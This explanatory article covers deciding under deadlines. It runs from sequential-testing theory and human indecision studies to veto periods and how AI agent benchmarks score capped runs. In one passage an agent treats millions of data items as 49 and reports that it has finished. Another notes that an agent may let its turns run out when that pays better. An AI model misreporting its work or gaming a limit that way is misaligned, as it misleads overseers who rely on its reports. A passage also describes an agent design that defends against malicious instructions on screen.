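Her chance of being right is 88% with a lead of five clues and 92% with a lead of six. To be at least 90% confident, she needs a lead of six, which takes about 25 clues on average.

With time for only five clues, she can never get there. If the shop makes her go with the majority of the five, she is right with probability

$$0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) \approx 0.68.$$

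So the shop gets no rulings if she insists on 90% confidence. If she drops that requirement, it gets a ruling on every claim, but nearly a third of the rulings are wrong.

She can often stop before the fifth clue without losing accuracy. If the first three clues agree, the last two can't change the majority. If one side leads by two after four clues, the fifth can't change it either. If she stops as soon as the majority is certain, she makes the same rulings with 4.1 clues on average. The lead she needs falls from three to two to one as the limit approaches.

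### Why the threshold should fall

Often a person doesn't know exactly when time will run out. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy for a decider who knows only how likely each possible deadline is. The policy minimizes

$$\Pr(\text{wrong answer in time}) + c\,\mathrm{E}[T] + d\,\Pr(\text{deadline missed}),$$

where $T$ is the time used, $c$ is the cost of each unit of time and $d$ is the cost of missing the deadline. A wrong answer costs 1.

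At each moment, the decider compares the expected loss from answering now with the expected loss from waiting for another signal. She should wait only if her belief is close enough to 50–50. Frazier and Yu prove that the range of beliefs in which she should wait never grows over time. If she holds the same belief one step later, the deadline is closer, so the expected loss from waiting is at least as high as before. If a deadline is certain to arrive eventually, the range shrinks to nothing, and from then on she should answer immediately, however unsure she is.

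The staff member's clues give a simple illustration. Suppose a right ruling earns one point, a wrong or late one earns nothing, and clues are free. If she is tied, a guess is worth 0.5. Another clue would make her 60% confident, but only if the deadline doesn't arrive first. If the chance that it does is $h$, waiting is worth $0.6(1-h)$, which is more than 0.5 only when $h$ is below one in six. Similar calculations give the lead at which she should stop:

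| Chance that time runs out before the next clue | Lead at which to decide |
|---|---|
| Under 2.7% | Three or more |
| 2.7% to 5.2% | Two |
| 5.2% to 16.7% | One |
| Over 16.7% | None, so guess if tied |

These figures assume that the risk stays the same from one clue to the next. If it rises during a claim, lower rows of the table start to apply, and she should sometimes stop even sooner than the figures indicate.

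In Frazier and Yu's simulations, the best decision threshold fell earlier when the deadline was more uncertain, because an early cutoff became more likely. They predict that people who are less sure how much time has passed should answer sooner and make more mistakes.

The proof requires that the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive as the wait goes on. It doesn't cover a courier who comes either at noon or late in the evening. If the courier hasn't come by ten past twelve, the staff member has plenty of time, and it may make sense to be more demanding again.

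The proof also assumes that $d$ is at least 0.5, so missing the deadline is never better than a blind guess. Frazier and Yu consider this reasonable in most circumstances, but the assumption could easily fail in a shop. If every unfinished claim goes to a skilled colleague with little penalty, an agent that only weakly favors one answer does best by letting its turns run out. The threshold may then rise as the limit approaches. A developer who sees an agent let its turns run out may need to change what happens at the limit, because more pressure to hurry wouldn't remove the reason to wait.

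### Whether people lower their thresholds

Researchers disagree about how closely people follow this policy. Vanderbilt University describes a dispute between the traditional view, that people wait until they have enough evidence, and a newer theory, urgency gating, that a growing need to decide also influences the decision.

In *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) judged that there was little earlier evidence for falling thresholds in people. They used a model of an ideal decider to find conditions in which a threshold should fall, then tested people under those conditions. People saw the evidence piece by piece, so the researchers could tell how far one side was ahead when each person chose. They report that people changed the slope of their thresholds in the direction the model predicted, but deviated systematically from the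 best policy.

*Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), however, cites a 2015 study in which fixed thresholds fitted most participants better than falling ones. It also notes that most experimenters can't observe a threshold directly and must infer it from choices and response times. People who must answer very quickly may not have time to lower their thresholds.

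A person's threshold for deciding can also fall for reasons unrelated to a deadline. If she faces a mix of easy and hard cases, evidence that stays evenly balanced for a long time suggests that the case is hard and that more evidence will help less than she had hoped. To separate this from the effect of a deadline, an experimenter would have to keep the difficulty of the cases the same and change only the time limit.

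People can also answer too early or too late. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, participants had to consider both what they saw and a reward that shrank as they waited, and they often answered too early. When they chose when to accept a gamble whose odds improved with time, they were mostly close to the best time or too late. The proposed explanation for the early answers is that time pressure made people lose some of the visual evidence they had gathered, so they didn't notice that waiting was helping.

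### Waiting until it is too late

Most of these experiments study how fast and how accurately people decide, but *Humans make an excessive number of indecisions under time constraints* looked at how often they fail to decide at all. Participants saw two targets and had to reach for the same one as a computer agent. They earned one point for a match and nothing for a mismatch or for failing to reach either target within 1,500 milliseconds. The computer started to move at a random moment, on average 1,000, 1,100 or 1,200 milliseconds into the trial, with either a small or a large spread around that average.

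A participant could guess early and match the computer half the time, or wait and copy its movement but risk being late. The best strategy can involve being late sometimes. For example, waiting still beats guessing if it leads to a match on 80% of trials and no answer on the other 20%.

The researchers built a model that chose the decision time with the highest expected score. It predicted fewer indecisions when the computer moved at around 1,200 milliseconds than at around 1,000, probably because a late movement leaves so little time to react that guessing is better. Participants instead had more indecisions in the 1,200-millisecond condition than in the 1,000-millisecond one, and more than the model predicted for the later time.

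Sullivan, Lokesh and colleagues (2025), in *Indecision under time pressure arises from suboptimal switching behaviour*, offer an explanation. In their experiment, too, people could react to what they saw or guess, and they failed to decide so often that they won less than they would have by guessing every time. Computer modeling suggested that people overlooked the delay in switching from reacting to guessing and the variation in that delay. A follow-up experiment found direct evidence of both.

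Suppose a participant needs 300 milliseconds to reach a target and plans to stop waiting at 1,150. She expects to arrive at 1,450, just in time. If the switch adds 100 milliseconds, she arrives at 1,550 and scores nothing. A more conservative plan would also leave room for switches that take longer than average.

People may also prefer acting on evidence to guessing, even when guessing would give better results. *Human Motor Planning Approaches but Fails to Achieve Optimal Indecisiveness*, a student project that seems to use the same task, raises this possibility. However, its participants did adjust their timing to allow for internal delays and came close to the best strategy.

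More time can increase the number of missed decisions. In *Humans utilize sensory evidence of others' intended action to make online decisions* (Lokesh, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), two people played a game in which each chose one of two targets while seeing the other's cursor. The "predator" won if their choices matched, and the "prey" won if they didn't. Players had 500, 850 or 1,500 milliseconds to reach a target, and anyone who didn't reach one in time scored nothing.

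With 500 milliseconds to choose, the players had no time to respond to each other and effectively chose at random. With more time, the predator followed and the prey dodged, and players who committed later than their opponents tended to win more. But players also failed to choose in time more often when they had 1,500 milliseconds than when they had 500. The extra time gave them a reason to wait, and sometimes they waited too long. Lokesh and colleagues compare this to "paralysis by analysis".

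### Simpler rules and postponed choices

People with many options and facts to consider can save time by changing how they choose. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people under moderate time pressure mainly worked faster. Under severe pressure, they also concentrated on fewer facts and switched to simpler rules.

When time is short, a simpler rule can lead to a better decision. Suppose the shop has to choose one of three couriers and knows the price, speed, damage rate and opening hours of each. Reading all twelve facts takes a minute, but the manager has twenty seconds, enough for four. If she assesses the couriers fully, one at a time, she reads all four facts about one and none about the other two. If she compares only damage rates, she learns the most important fact about all three and has time to spare.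 The full assessment is better only if she can finish it.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* also found a shift towards simpler strategies that take less mental effort, in a task where people learn by trying options. Earlier studies had mixed results on which options people favor under time pressure, and some found that it makes people more eager to pick uncertain ones.

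Dhar and Nowlis (1999), in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, ran five studies in which people could choose a product or put off the choice. Time pressure made people less likely to put it off when the options' conflicting advantages made the choice difficult, but not when there was little conflict. Dhar and Nowlis explain this partly by people's use of simpler rules that avoid trade-offs. For example, a shopper who compares only prices doesn't have to decide how much more to pay for a faster product.

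This result is surprising if people defer simply because they run out of time. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) models deferral in roughly that way, by adding a time limit to sequential sampling. In the example with 60% clues, suppose a person decides when one side leads by two. She is still undecided 48% of the time after two clues and 23% of the time after four, so a shorter limit should produce more deferral if nothing else changes. Dhar and Nowlis found less deferral under time pressure in difficult choices, so their shoppers must also have lowered their standards or changed their method.

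Postponing can also be a decision. In *Deciding Not to Decide*, people saw ratings of a stock one at a time and could buy it, reject it or wait for the next rating. The researchers modeled waiting as a third option with its own threshold. To check this, they had 20 more people press a button whenever they wanted another rating, and the model reproduced the pattern of response times for all three actions. Pressing that button is different from still weighing the last rating when time runs out, even though in both cases the person has neither bought nor rejected the stock.

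Emergency commanders face a harder version of the problem, because every option may cost lives. Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and colleagues call it "decision inertia" when commanders keep deliberating over such options without benefit. A deadline might force them to act, but it would help to know which stage they are stuck at.

In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, 398 people made almost 4,000 decisions in critical-incident scenarios. They took 25 seconds on average to understand a situation, about five to make an initial choice, and just over one to commit to it, though in one case committing took 68 seconds. Such long delays may be more common in real emergencies, where a wrong choice can harm people.

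The shop could measure its refund agent in the same way by recording when the agent has the facts, when it first favors a ruling and when it enters one. If the agent usually leans towards approval by turn four but doesn't act until turn nine, more turns for reading the policy won't help.

### What could apply to AI agents

Like a person, an agent that demands more confidence than its evidence can provide won't decide before the limit, and one that risks being cut off should accept less confidence as time passes. To test whether a language model does either, a developer could give it a series of clues that are each right 60% of the time. The developer would vary the deadline and record how far ahead one answer is when the model decides. The clues have to be new, because rereading the same blurred photo five times doesn't give an agent five independent signals.

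Agents could also switch too late. The refund agent needs several turns to carry out an approval, so if it searches for evidence until one turn remains, it can't approve the claim. Similarly, the participant who gives up at 1,150 milliseconds has too little time left to stop watching and move her hand to a target.

The case for simpler rules applies only partly to AI agents, because it depends on how long each fact takes to examine. A language model can read all twelve facts about the couriers in one message. If it needs a separate tool call for each fact, its situation is closer to that of the manager with twenty seconds.

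A person under a deadline may freeze because she fears blame, or decide badly at the end of a long shift. An agent that runs out of turns might produce a similar record without stress or fatigue. Rest, training and reassurance might help the person, but they would make little sense for software with an unlimited search loop.

### Working with automated advice

A person with little time might decide better with help from an AI system, or might lose time reading its output. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested both possibilities with 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy in their jobs. They watched videos from two startups seeking money on Kickstarter, listed pros and cons, and picked the startup they expected to do better. The startup selling a water-filter bottle had succeeded, while the one selling a charging device had failed.

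Some participants had unlimited time. Others had three minutes to watch and assess each video and 20 seconds to choose, with the remaining time shown on the screen. About half of each group had a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It had the video transcripts and could list pros and cons, but it had no information about which startup succeeded. The table shows the share of people who picked the successful startup.

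| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62.1% | 65.9% |
| Time limit | 54.3% | 64.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure, although the results point that way. Under a time limit, the gain of 10.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain. The study also used only one pair of startups, and the chatbot's lists may have happened to favor the bottle. A second pair in which the lists favored the startup that failed could have given the opposite result.

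People under a time limit considered fewer kinds of pros and cons, and people with the chatbot considered more. The number of kinds considered had almost no correlation with picking the right startup. The chatbot didn't make the deadline feel easier. Among people with a time limit, perceived time pressure averaged 4.3 without the chatbot and 5.6 with it. Chatbot users also reported more information overload and less sense that the assessment was their own.

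The chatbot in the experiment mainly supplied arguments, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people follow AI advice more readily when they are rushed. It also excluded 13 people who had a chatbot but didn't use it, some of whom may have ignored it because they were short of time. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues studied reliance more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), in which people solved logic puzzles with various forms of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used each form, and those who relied on the AI too much used it differently from those who didn't.

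Following advice under time pressure can be reasonable when there is too little time to gather enough evidence against it. Suppose a refund agent's recommendations are right 80% of the time, which gives odds of four to one. The staff member checking them gathers clues that are each right 60% of the time, independently of the agent's mistakes. Three clues against a recommendation, with none for it, reduce its odds by a factor of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$, so it is still more likely to be right than wrong. Four reduce them by a factor of 5.1, which makes it more likely to be wrong.

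If the reviewer has time to check only three clues, she should accept the agent's recommendation whatever they show. With five clues, she should overrule the agent only if all five point against it. That happens for 7.8% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones, so her check raises accuracy only from 80% to 80.7%. A rushed human check may therefore add little beyond a formal sign-off. The shop would gain more by giving her fewer claims and more time for each, or better evidence than the agent had.

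### When silence counts as a decision

Some systems give a person a deadline for overruling the computer. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) lists ten ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer. At one level, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it chooses an action and informs the person in time to stop it. In a later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), one level gives the person a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out.

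The refund shop could use such a veto by having the agent announce each ruling and carry it out an hour later unless a member of staff objects. Every claim then gets a ruling on time. But if nobody objects, the shop can't tell whether someone read the claim and agreed, was still thinking about it, or never saw it.

Suppose the agent rules wrongly on ten claims out of 100. Staff open only half of the claims within the hour and catch 80% of the errors in those they open. With a timed veto, they stop four wrong rulings and six take effect. If each ruling needed approval instead, only one wrong ruling would take effect within the hour, but 50 claims would still be waiting. The better arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong refund does compared with a late one.

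Rules for automated driving use a different default. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it must issue a request and normally keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre normally starts at least ten seconds after the request, but a severe failure can justify starting it immediately.

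If the driver doesn't respond to a request for help, the car stops. Stopping on a busy road is dangerous, but it is safer than continuing indefinitely without a response. For a refund, the equivalent is to leave the money where it is and pass the claim to another member of staff.

Ten seconds would be too short for a veto period, because a reviewer has to understand a case, while a driver at first only has to take control. In the critical-incident scenarios, people needed about 30 seconds on average to understand the situation, choose and commit, and many needed longer. The shop also has to decide when the veto period starts. If a one-hour period starts when the software sends the notice, a reviewer who opens the notice after 55 minutes has five minutes left. If ten notices arrived together, she has 30 seconds for each.

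## How benchmarks should count unfinished runs

To choose a limit or compare two agents, the shop has to test agents on claims where it knows the right ruling, and some runs will end without a ruling. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, usually counts these runs as failures. It often also counts wrong decisions, refusals and crashes under the same label, so the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the agent needs more time.

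### Outcomes behind the word "failed"

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built an agent that looks at a computer screen and works the mouse and keyboard. Emails and web posts can contain malicious instructions, so the model that plans the agent's actions sees only the trusted parts of the screen. If it needs something from a hidden part, it asks a second model, and it must confirm the reply through a trusted source before acting on it. Seip and colleagues sorted the agent's failures into five groups:

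| Outcome | What happened | On the kettle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | The planning model ran out of turns without reporting that it had finished, failed or abstained | Still looking for the order on turn ten |
| Step limit | The agent ran out of actions on a long task, such as collecting invoices from several emails | Still reading the policy, with one clause left |
| Wrong result | The agent reported that it had finished, but the scoring program disagreed | Approves a claim it should reject |
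| Abstention | The agent could not confirm a value it needed, and stopped | Refers the claim because the photo is blurred |
| Declared failure | The agent reported that it was giving up | Reports that it can't open the customer's account |

A run that ends at the turn limit scores 0 because the agent recorded no final action. The list gives no counts, so it doesn't show how many failures a higher limit might fix. It does show that the label "limit reached" covers different kinds of failure. In the runs that hit the turn limit, the agent typically knew what it was looking for but couldn't find it on the masked screen, and the second model kept refusing its requests. In the runs that hit the step limit, the agent met few refusals and wasn't stuck in a loop, so more steps would probably help.

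Abstaining may also be the right result. One task asks the agent to send $100 to a shop using an account number that appears only on an untrusted page. Seip and colleagues write that no agent can do this safely under their rules. Their agent fails the task, while an ordinary agent that trusts the page completes it and gets credit.

Crashes are a sixth outcome. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, has separate settings for errors and limits, and lets developers retry a crashed run or score it as it stands. Although server faults reveal little about the agent, leaving crashed runs out of the average makes the agent look faster than it is, because long runs have more chances to crash. If each turn has a 2% chance of a fault, 92% of four-turn runs will finish without one, but only 67% of twenty-turn runs will.

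The mix of outcomes can matter more than the pass rate. Suppose two refund agents each rule correctly on 70 of 100 claims. The first rules wrongly on the other 30, while the second rules wrongly on 5, refers 15 to a person and reaches its limit on 10. If, as before, a right ruling earns the shop £20 and a wrong one loses it £60, the first agent loses the shop £400 and the second earns it £1,100 before the cost of its 25 open claims. The two agents would be equally good only if each open claim cost £60.

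### Averages with missing runs

Suppose the shop tests an agent on ten claims with a cap of 20 turns. Six runs finish, in 4 turns on average, and four reach the cap. There are at least three ways to calculate the average length of a run:

| Treatment of the four capped runs | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 24 / 6 | 4 turns |
| Count each as 20 turns | (24 + 80) / 10 | 10.4 turns |
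| Count each as 40 turns | (24 + 160) / 10 | 18.4 turns |

The last method comes from contests between solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the contest ranks solvers by their total running time plus twice the time limit for every problem they don't solve. The limit is 5,000 seconds, so each unsolved problem adds 10,000 seconds to a solver's total.

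Leaving out the capped runs can make a better agent look worse. Suppose a second agent finishes the same six claims in the same total of 24 turns, and also finishes two of the hard ones in 16 turns each. Its average over finished runs is 7 turns, compared with 4 for the first agent. If capped runs count as 20 turns, the second agent averages 9.6 turns and the first averages 10.4. Under the contest rule, the averages are 13.6 and 18.4.

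None of these figures is the average number of turns the agent needs. The four capped runs are censored, which means we know only that each would have taken more than 20 turns. The true average is therefore above 10.4, and if one of the runs is an endless loop, there is no finite average. We can still find the median, because more than half the runs finished and it doesn't depend on how long the other four would have taken.

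Averages that include capped runs also change with the cap. If the shop raises it to 40 and the same four runs still don't finish, the two higher averages become 18.4 and 34.4, although the agent hasn't changed. These averages are useful only for comparing agents under the same cap.

The contest rule also needs a check on the answers. SAT Competition requires solvers in its main contest to supply certificates that a proof checker can verify, so a solver can't win by guessing quickly. A refund agent that rejected every claim in three turns would average 3, the best possible score. The shop should count wrong rulings as unsolved or report accuracy separately.

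### Completion curves

A completion curve shows the share of runs that have reached a correct decision by each point. Suppose the six finished runs above took 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 turns, and all six rulings were right. The curve is at 30% after three turns, 50% after five and 60% after six, then stays flat until turn 20. The four capped runs each continued for 14 turns after turn six, 56 in total, without reaching a ruling, so a cap of six would have given the same rulings. If the sixth run had finished on turn 19 instead, the shop would have more reason to try a cap above 20.

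McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve for $N$ runs as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \leq t).$$

Here $s_i$ is run $i$'s final score, usually 1 or 0, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \leq t)$ is 1 once the run has reached that point and 0 before. A run that ends in a wrong ruling adds nothing at any $t$. It isn't censored, because the agent had finished, so more time would not have changed the result.

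This curve can never fall, because McFadyen and colleagues let the agents submit many answers and counted the best one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores dropped on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The shop can't pick the best of several rulings after the fact, so its curve should use the ruling it would have carried out at each point.

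If runs have different caps, simple counting gives the wrong completion curve. Suppose the shop caps ten runs at turn 10 and another ten at turn 20. In the first group, five finish. In the second, four finish by turn 10 and three more by turn 20. That makes 12 of 20 runs, or 60%, but five of the unfinished runs were stopped at turn 10. The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, treats each period separately. In the first ten turns, 9 of 20 runs finish, leaving 55% unfinished. In the next ten, 3 of the 6 runs still going finish, which halves the unfinished share to 27.5%. The estimated completion rate by turn 20 is 72.5%. This assumes that the shop didn't give the shorter cap to the harder claims.

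### How much a cap can hide

McFadyen and colleagues tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with token budgets far above the usual ones. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about the same on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 of its problems. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. So a small gain on one benchmark is no evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help on another.

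AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an estimated 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they were estimated to reach the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The higher cap also made progress between models look faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

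In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) also treats an agent's score as a function of the money, time or tokens it uses. METR usually draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's. If that is right, an agent can outperform a person on a small budget but fall behind on a large one.

A single long run shows what a lower cap would have produced only if the agent would have worked the same way under that cap. In a comment on the 2026 forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt makes this objection to cost curves based on METR's tests. The curves show what happens if someone cuts the agent off early, and he expects that agents aiming for a smaller budget would do much better.

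### What benchmarks score at the limit

| Test | What the limit or score counts | Result for unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Any mix of time, messages, turns, tokens and money | The software scores whatever output exists |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | Usually up to 250 turns | Pass or fail on software tests |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a command line) | Usually up to 3.3 hours | Pass or fail on software tests |
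| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | Actions, compared with a person's | Zero for each unfinished level |

In the programming benchmarks, software tests judge the code, not the agent's closing message. Suppose an agent repaired the fault on turn 12 and was still tidying up when it reached the limit on turn 250. It passes if the testing software submits the code as it stands, but fails if the agent must submit its own work. Seip and colleagues' rule is closer to requiring the agent to submit, since a run without a final action scores 0 regardless of what is on the screen.

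UK AISI's Inspect handles a helper agent's limit differently from a limit on the whole run. If a helper that the main agent called as a tool runs out of turns, the main agent gets a message and carries on. The refund agent could still decide a claim after its policy-searching helper had failed. A report that gives only the limit on the whole run would leave out these smaller failures.

ARC-AGI-3 builds the cost of slow work into the score. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the formula for a completed level as

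$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a typical person needed and $a$ is the number the agent used. If the person needed 40 actions, an agent that uses 80 scores 0.25 and one that uses 200 scores 0.04. Finishing a level that slowly is worth hardly more than not finishing it. Getting stuck costs more, because later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that never gets past level three scores at most $(1+2)/15 = 20\%$. Thinking is free under this formula. An agent that deliberates for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that moves at once.

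Unfinished runs also affect the human baseline. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people try each game, and the baseline for a level is the action count of the middle person among those who completed it. Suppose five people finish a level in 30, 35, 40, 60 and 90 actions and the other five don't finish. The baseline is 40, although only three of the ten people finished in 40 actions or fewer.

The baseline used to be even stricter. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that the benchmark switched its baseline from the second-best person to the median on April 14, 2026, raised the maximum score per level from 1 to 1.15, and changed fifteen of the games. With the five people above, the same 70-action run would score 25% under the old baseline of 35 actions and about 33% under the new one.

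### The $300 cap on Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget.

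Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The larger budgets may not be the only reason it solved the other three, because most problems also got several attempts. Readers can examine each problem separately using the costs reported in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

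Problem 1 needed only a higher cap. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software charged it at a cheaper model's rates, and attempts that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572. In that same benchmark run, Astra disproved the conjecture for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score because it cost more than $300. Their figures show what the run would have scored with other caps:

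| Cap per problem | Problems solved in the benchmark run |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $225 | 1 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $450 | 3 |

Problem 548 needed another attempt or a different setup, since the benchmark attempt failed after costing more than $540 and a later one succeeded for $363. Solving Problem 571 cost $617, more than any benchmark attempt, and Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts. The budget, the extra attempts and the changed setup may all have helped with Problem 571. More attempts at $300 each might not have solved any of the three problems, since every successful attempt on them cost more than that.

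Luck matters even for problems that Astra solves reliably. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and problem 126 in all four, at $154 to $249. Under a $200 cap, four of the six attempts at problem 74 and two of the four at problem 126 would have succeeded. One attempt at each would then have solved 1.2 problems on average, but the actual benchmark run would have solved neither.

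Greenblatt's objection also applies to these calculations. Astra had a tool that reported its remaining budget, and because of the wrong prices, the tool showed about $140 left when Astra had spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that Astra might have behaved differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

Repeated attempts also change what a score means. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI reports the two results separately and still gives Astra's score as 3%. Some of the problems Astra missed in the benchmark run can be solved, since people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

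### A test of what a limit does

No study described so far varies the limit, whether the agent knows about it, and whether the agent can abstain, all in one experiment. The shop could do this with old claims where it knows the right ruling. Half should have a clear answer, and the other half should lack a deciding fact, so that the right outcome is a referral.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
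|---|---|
| Low cap or high cap | How many failures come only from a lack of time |
| Limit hidden or disclosed | Whether knowing about the limit changes when or how the agent decides |
| Limit stated in turns or in seconds | Which unit the agent can plan around |
| "Refer" allowed or removed | Whether the rulings that replace referrals are right |
| Claims with or without an answer | Whether the agent refers the claims it should |

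Hidden limits need the fewest runs. A hidden limit can't influence the agent, so the shop can run each claim once with a high cap, record the turn and the time at every step, and then work out what any lower cap on turns or time would have given. A disclosed limit needs new runs for every cap and unit. The hidden runs also help to match the units. If a typical run reaches turn 10 after 90 seconds, a 90-second limit is a fair counterpart to a ten-turn limit. Without such a match, a difference in results between the units may only mean that one limit was tighter. The comparison of clocks with message limits in the job negotiation had this problem.

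A benchmark can also state a limit without enforcing it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens to build a cheap tool that could process a huge dataset. In an extra experiment, the agents still read about the budget, but the software no longer stopped them when they exceeded it. Without the forced stop, GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled on one task and rose by 60% on another. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped by itself. One agent treated its data as 49 items when there were millions, and reported that it had finished with almost 99% of its budget left.

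For every run, the shop should record which of the six outcomes occurred and the agent's provisional ruling at several points, which it can get by forcing answers from copies of the run. If it recorded only correct rulings, the test would reward guessing, as most benchmarks do. When "refer" is not available, every ruling on a claim without an answer is a guess, so the shop should separately measure how often the agent rules on those claims anyway.

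### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Each side of the comparison then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For 45% against 55%, this gives about 390 runs on each side. Rates near 0% or 100% vary less, so 5% against 15% needs only about 140. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the number.

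The comparisons can share runs. Three disclosed caps, two units and two settings for "refer" make 12 conditions, and 65 runs in each make 780. These split into 390 with a limit in turns and 390 with a limit in seconds, and also into 390 with "refer" and 390 without. Another 390 runs with a hidden limit bring the total to 1,170. The claims without an answer need another 1,170, so the whole test takes 2,340 runs.

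That is enough to measure the average effect of each change, but not the effect of every combination. To find out whether removing "refer" does 10 points more damage with a time limit than with a turn limit, the shop would need about four times as many disclosed runs. It should also decide in advance which comparison matters most, because with five independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

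The formula assumes independent runs, and 390 runs on the same ten claims would mostly show how the agent does on those ten. The shop should instead use many different claims, run each one under both conditions, and look only at the claims where the outcome changes. If a disclosed limit turns 15% of claims from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 155 claims, each run twice, are enough to detect the 10-point gain. Detecting the same gain takes more claims if more of them change in both directions. For example, it takes about 310 if 25% go from wrong to right and 15% from right to wrong.
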